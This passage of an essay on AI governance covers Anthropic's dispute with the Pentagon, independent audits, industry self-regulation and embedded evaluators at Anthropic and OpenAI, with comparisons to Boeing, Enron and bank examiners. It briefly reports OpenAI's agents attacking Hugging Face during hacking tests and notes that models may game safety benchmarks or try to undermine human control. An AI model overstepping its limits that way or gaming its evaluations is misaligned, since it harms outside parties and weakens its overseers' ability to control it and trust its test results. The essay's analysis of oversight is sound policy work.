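Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former officials from both parties backed the request (Vincent, DefenseScoop, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed the case as ongoing in mid-November (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

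A company's limits, which existed only in a contract, turned out to be a weak check on the state. Anthropic couldn't see what the department asked Claude to do, so it would probably have learned of a breach only from a leak. The department could also change suppliers. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September it was about to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models. Anthropic did make the department's demand public, which allowed voters and Congress to debate it, as they couldn't have done if the company had quietly agreed.

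The state's power over the company was far greater, and the department used it to remove a safeguard. An agency with the power to block models could face the same pressure from a president who wanted a developer to drop its limits. This is the most troubling objection to regulation, because it applies to any power that can seriously hurt a company. But the government did this with existing procurement and security laws and without an AI regulator, so refusing to create an agency would leave those powers in place.

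Thayer is right that a company shouldn't set the terms of war, but the official who wants to use the weapon shouldn't set them alone either. Congress could write limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance into statutes that bind the department whichever supplier it chooses. The laws that Europe and California have passed so far don't set such limits. The EU's AI Act exempts military systems, and California's law regulates developers, not the armed forces that buy from them.

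## Could independent auditors supply what companies and agencies lack?

A company's safety team relies on the company for its pay, and American regulators now answer to the president. Independent auditors might avoid both problems. They would check how AI companies behave and report what they find, as accounting firms do with company accounts.

Outsiders can find faults even in ordinary systems. August (2026), in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, describes auditing a university chatbot meant to answer general questions about things like the academic calendar. She found that it had started opening students' personal records. The engineers fixed the fault but kept no official record of it, because no rule required one. August could examine the system only because the university had invited her. She wants the law to require independent audits of test environments as well as finished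 products.

### A written standard and people to check it

Gadinis believes AI companies already have most of the procedures they need. He would add a written standard that frontier developers must meet and a corps of auditors to verify that each one does. California has begun to register auditors, but Gadinis asks what standard they are supposed to hold companies to.

His model is accounting. In 1973, professional accounting bodies set up a committee in London to write international standards. He calls the committee a club, and says it changed only because the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, would not otherwise recognise its rules. In 2001, a new board took over. Its members worked full time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009, a group of securities regulators has had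 a say in appointments but not in the content of the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the standards.

This design keeps politicians away from the details, as Gadinis wants. But it needed governments to make the committee independent and then to make companies follow its standards. Without similar government pressure, an AI company could ignore a private standard or choose a weaker one.

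Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR staff who investigated the attack on Hugging Face, doubts that there is enough to audit yet. Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. A model may also do well on a safety benchmark because it learned in training to game it. An accountant can check a company's cash against the bank's records, but nobody has a comparable record of what a model would do given the chance.

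Her objection is a good reason not to let auditors certify a model as safe, but it matters less for audits of procedures. A standard could require staff to confirm before every hacking test that the agents cannot reach the internet, and to stop the test if isolated agents start exchanging messages. OpenAI did neither before its agents attacked Hugging Face. An auditor could check for both steps in the company's records, although a company that followed every procedure could still train a dangerous model.

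### An industry body under government supervision

According to Gadinis, the US Treasury wants a version of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) for AI. FINRA is a private body that polices more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. Nearly all firms that deal with the public have to join and pay its fees. It writes rules, inspects its members and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. The AI version would report to a Treasury official.

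A self-regulatory body for AI, modeled on FINRA in the brokerage industry, could pay higher salaries than a government agency and hire people who know the industry. But FINRA has so many members that none can easily dominate it, whereas an AI body would rely on only about half a dozen leading American developers, each providing a large share of its budget and many of its experts.

A private body also has limited power to shut a company down. In November 2024, a federal appeals court ruled in a preliminary decision that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage before the SEC could review the case. Expulsion, the most serious penalty, therefore depends on the SEC, and Gadinis objects that the president can now dismiss the officials who run it.

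The American nuclear industry shows that a small industry can sometimes police itself well. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the companies that ran reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its inspectors, some on loan from other companies, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. Chief executives learn how their plants compare with others, and a bad grade can raise a plant's insurance premium. The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by 2000. Stricter regulation after the accident was partly responsible for the drop.

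Joseph Rees explains in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that the companies cooperated because another serious accident at any plant could have ruined them all. But the institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant after finding that operators had slept on duty. The institute's president then sent the owner's board a damning letter, and the company's two top executives soon left. The institute's criticism had far more effect after a public regulator had shut down the reactors.

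AI companies also have reason to fear one another's accidents, but a company that delays a model might lose customers to a rival. Most electricity companies in the 1980s didn't face that risk when they closed a plant for repairs, because they had local monopolies.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model is not enough, because incidents like the attack on Hugging Face happen much earlier in development. The danger also depends on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and an evaluator can't learn about these procedures by questioning the model.

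METR had already tried a lighter arrangement with several companies in early 2026. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. Each company then approved what METR could disclose.

Anthropic went further in October, when its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's and said that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate. The team of six has company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto METR's reports, as Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

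METR staff had been working at Anthropic since August, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They did the equivalent of about two and a half people's full-time work over eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but wrote that 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it.

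METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a legitimate reason, especially for anyone who wants AI development to slow down, but the redactions leave readers unable to check the conclusion themselves. METR could at least tell them which important evidence was missing.

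METR still told the public something Anthropic had not. Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. Readers of the public version could reasonably have imagined a much lower number.

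METR also disagreed with Anthropic publicly. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it accepted that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. When Anthropic planned to revise an earlier report after a review, METR published both its original assessment and an updated one so readers could see what had changed.

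OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups in November. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce does not have that level of access.

| Evaluator | What it can examine | Scale | Main limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and non-public information | Six people | Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto a report |
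| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Six people for four months | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and past transcripts | Six weeks | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can publish nothing about internal-only models |
| METR at OpenAI | Samples and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Two assessments planned | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
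| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Continuing collaboration | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides equipment. METR gets most of its income from donations and a small part from a contract with the EU's AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies but uses large amounts of free computing from them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role, by contrast, looks much like contract work. Goodfire may make the models safer, but the public shouldn't count it as an independent check.

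The limits on talking to staff may matter more than the limits on publishing. Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). It also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that no evaluator has access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

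An evaluator who could read staff messages and talk to anyone might have put together the warnings that OpenAI missed before the Hugging Face attack, while one who saw only the training data that OpenAI selected probably would not have. The need for broader access is more pressing because OpenAI dismissed three researchers in October, one of whom says the company objected to how he had communicated with METR.

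OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. Apollo and Transluce are also allowed to say publicly how the limits affected their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reports that Apollo has already done so and quotes Nightingale's concern that Apollo may be unable to reach a definitive finding.

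### How bank examiners differ

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. The daily work may well be similar, but examiners have much more power. An American bank can't choose its examiners or refuse to show them its records, and it pays fees at rates its regulator sets. If it ignores a serious problem, the regulator can fine it, remove executives or stop it from doing certain business. In February 2018, after scandals over fake accounts, the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017. The limit lasted until June 2025.

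Karpf is right that Anthropic's comparison leaves out the penalties. If METR found a serious problem, Anthropic could ignore it or end the arrangement. Other companies could avoid the embarrassment of such a finding by never inviting METR in.

But penalties help only if officials use them. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks had. The Federal Reserve's own review found that the supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. Bank examiners also generally can't publish their findings, so customers didn't know how many warnings there were. METR, by contrast, can warn the public but cannot compel the company to act.

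Publicity has some effect. NPR reports that METR's findings about Anthropic prompted calls for new regulation. Later that month, Anthropic announced it would delay its next model. METR's report may have added pressure, but Anthropic already had the data, so the delay isn't good evidence that an evaluator can slow a reluctant developer.

Karpf's worry about salaries applies less to METR than to evaluators in general. METR secured about $71 million in commitments in six months, enough to pay 88 people $400,000 a year for two years. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. However, its donors include individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm that has invested in Anthropic, so its funding is not entirely separate from the industry.

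### What happened at Boeing, Enron and Indian factories

Boeing's 737 MAX shows how binding law can fail when the company's own employees do the checking. By November 2016, the Federal Aviation Administration had delegated 79 of the plane's 91 certification plans to Boeing. The employees who certified the work on the agency's behalf reported to Boeing managers. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

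The Federal Aviation Administration always had the power to stop the Boeing 737 MAX, but it didn't know enough about the flight-control software to use that power before the first crash. In 2020, Congress required the agency to approve the individual manufacturer employees who certify planes on its behalf, banned interference with their work and protected their right to talk to the agency directly. OpenAI, by contrast, restricts direct contact by requiring evaluators to involve the company before talking to certain staff.

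Access was not the main problem for Enron's outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, whose staff had permanent offices in Enron's headquarters. In February 2001, Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that annual fees from Enron could reach $100 million, and decided to keep it. The next month, Andersen took one of its own experts, Carl Bass, off Enron matters after Enron complained about him. Bass had objected to some of Enron's accounting. Enron went bankrupt that December.

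The 2002 law that created a board to inspect auditors also put a committee of independent directors in charge of hiring and paying the auditor, and banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. The board could inspect some of these auditors but not others, because their governments refused to allow it. Auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail. But inspectors can have divided loyalties too. In 2019, the accounting firm KPMG paid $50 million partly because it had hired people from the board and obtained secret lists of the audits the board planned to inspect.

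The best evidence that private auditors can work comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire an auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) studied 473 factories. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 per cent exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did.

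So out of 100 factories, 93 received a clean report, and at least 52 of those were breaking the limit. Even a factory with a clean report was more likely than not to be in violation.

The researchers randomly selected a group of factories, assigned their auditors by lot and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. They also sent other engineers to repeat some of the measurements, and later paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit. If the same 59 factories in 100 had exceeded it, only about 10 of 51 clean reports would have been wrong. The factories also cut their pollution, presumably because the regulator could close them and now had more accurate information. The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered most.

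### Five tests of independence

These cases suggest five things to check about an auditor: who appoints it, who pays it, what it can see, who learns its full findings and who can stop the product. The table applies them to the main examples.

| Check | Who appoints | Who pays | What the checker can see | Who learns the full findings | Who can stop the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing's certifiers before 2020 | Boeing | Boeing | Nearly everything | Boeing's managers first | The aviation agency |
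| Andersen at Enron | Enron | Enron | Nearly everything | Enron | Nobody directly, though Andersen could refuse to approve the accounts |
| Gujarat's auditors in the experiment | Researchers, by lot | A central fund | Pollution at the factory | The state regulator | The state regulator |
| The nuclear institute | The companies jointly | The companies | The plant's operations | The companies' executives | The nuclear regulator |
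| Bank examiners | The agency | Banks, at rates the agency sets | The bank's records | The agency and the bank | The agency |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | Nearly what an employee can see | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves the staff | Transluce's own funders | What OpenAI selects | OpenAI and a board committee | OpenAI and the committee |

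An arrangement can fail one test of independence and still work. Nuclear companies paid their own inspectors, but no single company could dismiss them, and a regulator could close a plant. Boeing both paid its certifiers and could dismiss them, and the Federal Aviation Administration's power to ground planes did not make up for that.

METR does better than Andersen on payment and about as well on access, but its independence is weaker in other ways. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and doubts that these staff would meet the rules for accountants. He also considers METR too small for the job and notes that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. He comes close to calling the arrangement an attempt to evade oversight, but that is harder to reconcile with METR's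 public disagreements with Anthropic.

Transluce has much less access, but it will give its complete report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee can act on the findings by halting a release. But it is part of OpenAI's own governance, and the failed attempt to remove Altman in 2023 shows how hard it can be for such a body to use its powers.

The main gap in all these arrangements is that the company chooses its evaluator and decides what to do with the findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if their findings don't affect a company's decisions. A law could have an independent body assign evaluators, pay them from a common fund as in Gujarat, and send their unredacted reports to an authority that can stop a model. Companies could still keep trade secrets out of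 the public version.

Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can already appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, and METR advises the AI Office. The Office could therefore use outside experts to offset some of its staff shortage. But a company may tell an evaluator less if it knows the regulator will hear everything. Banks have the same incentive, so the law doesn't let them decide what their examiners see.
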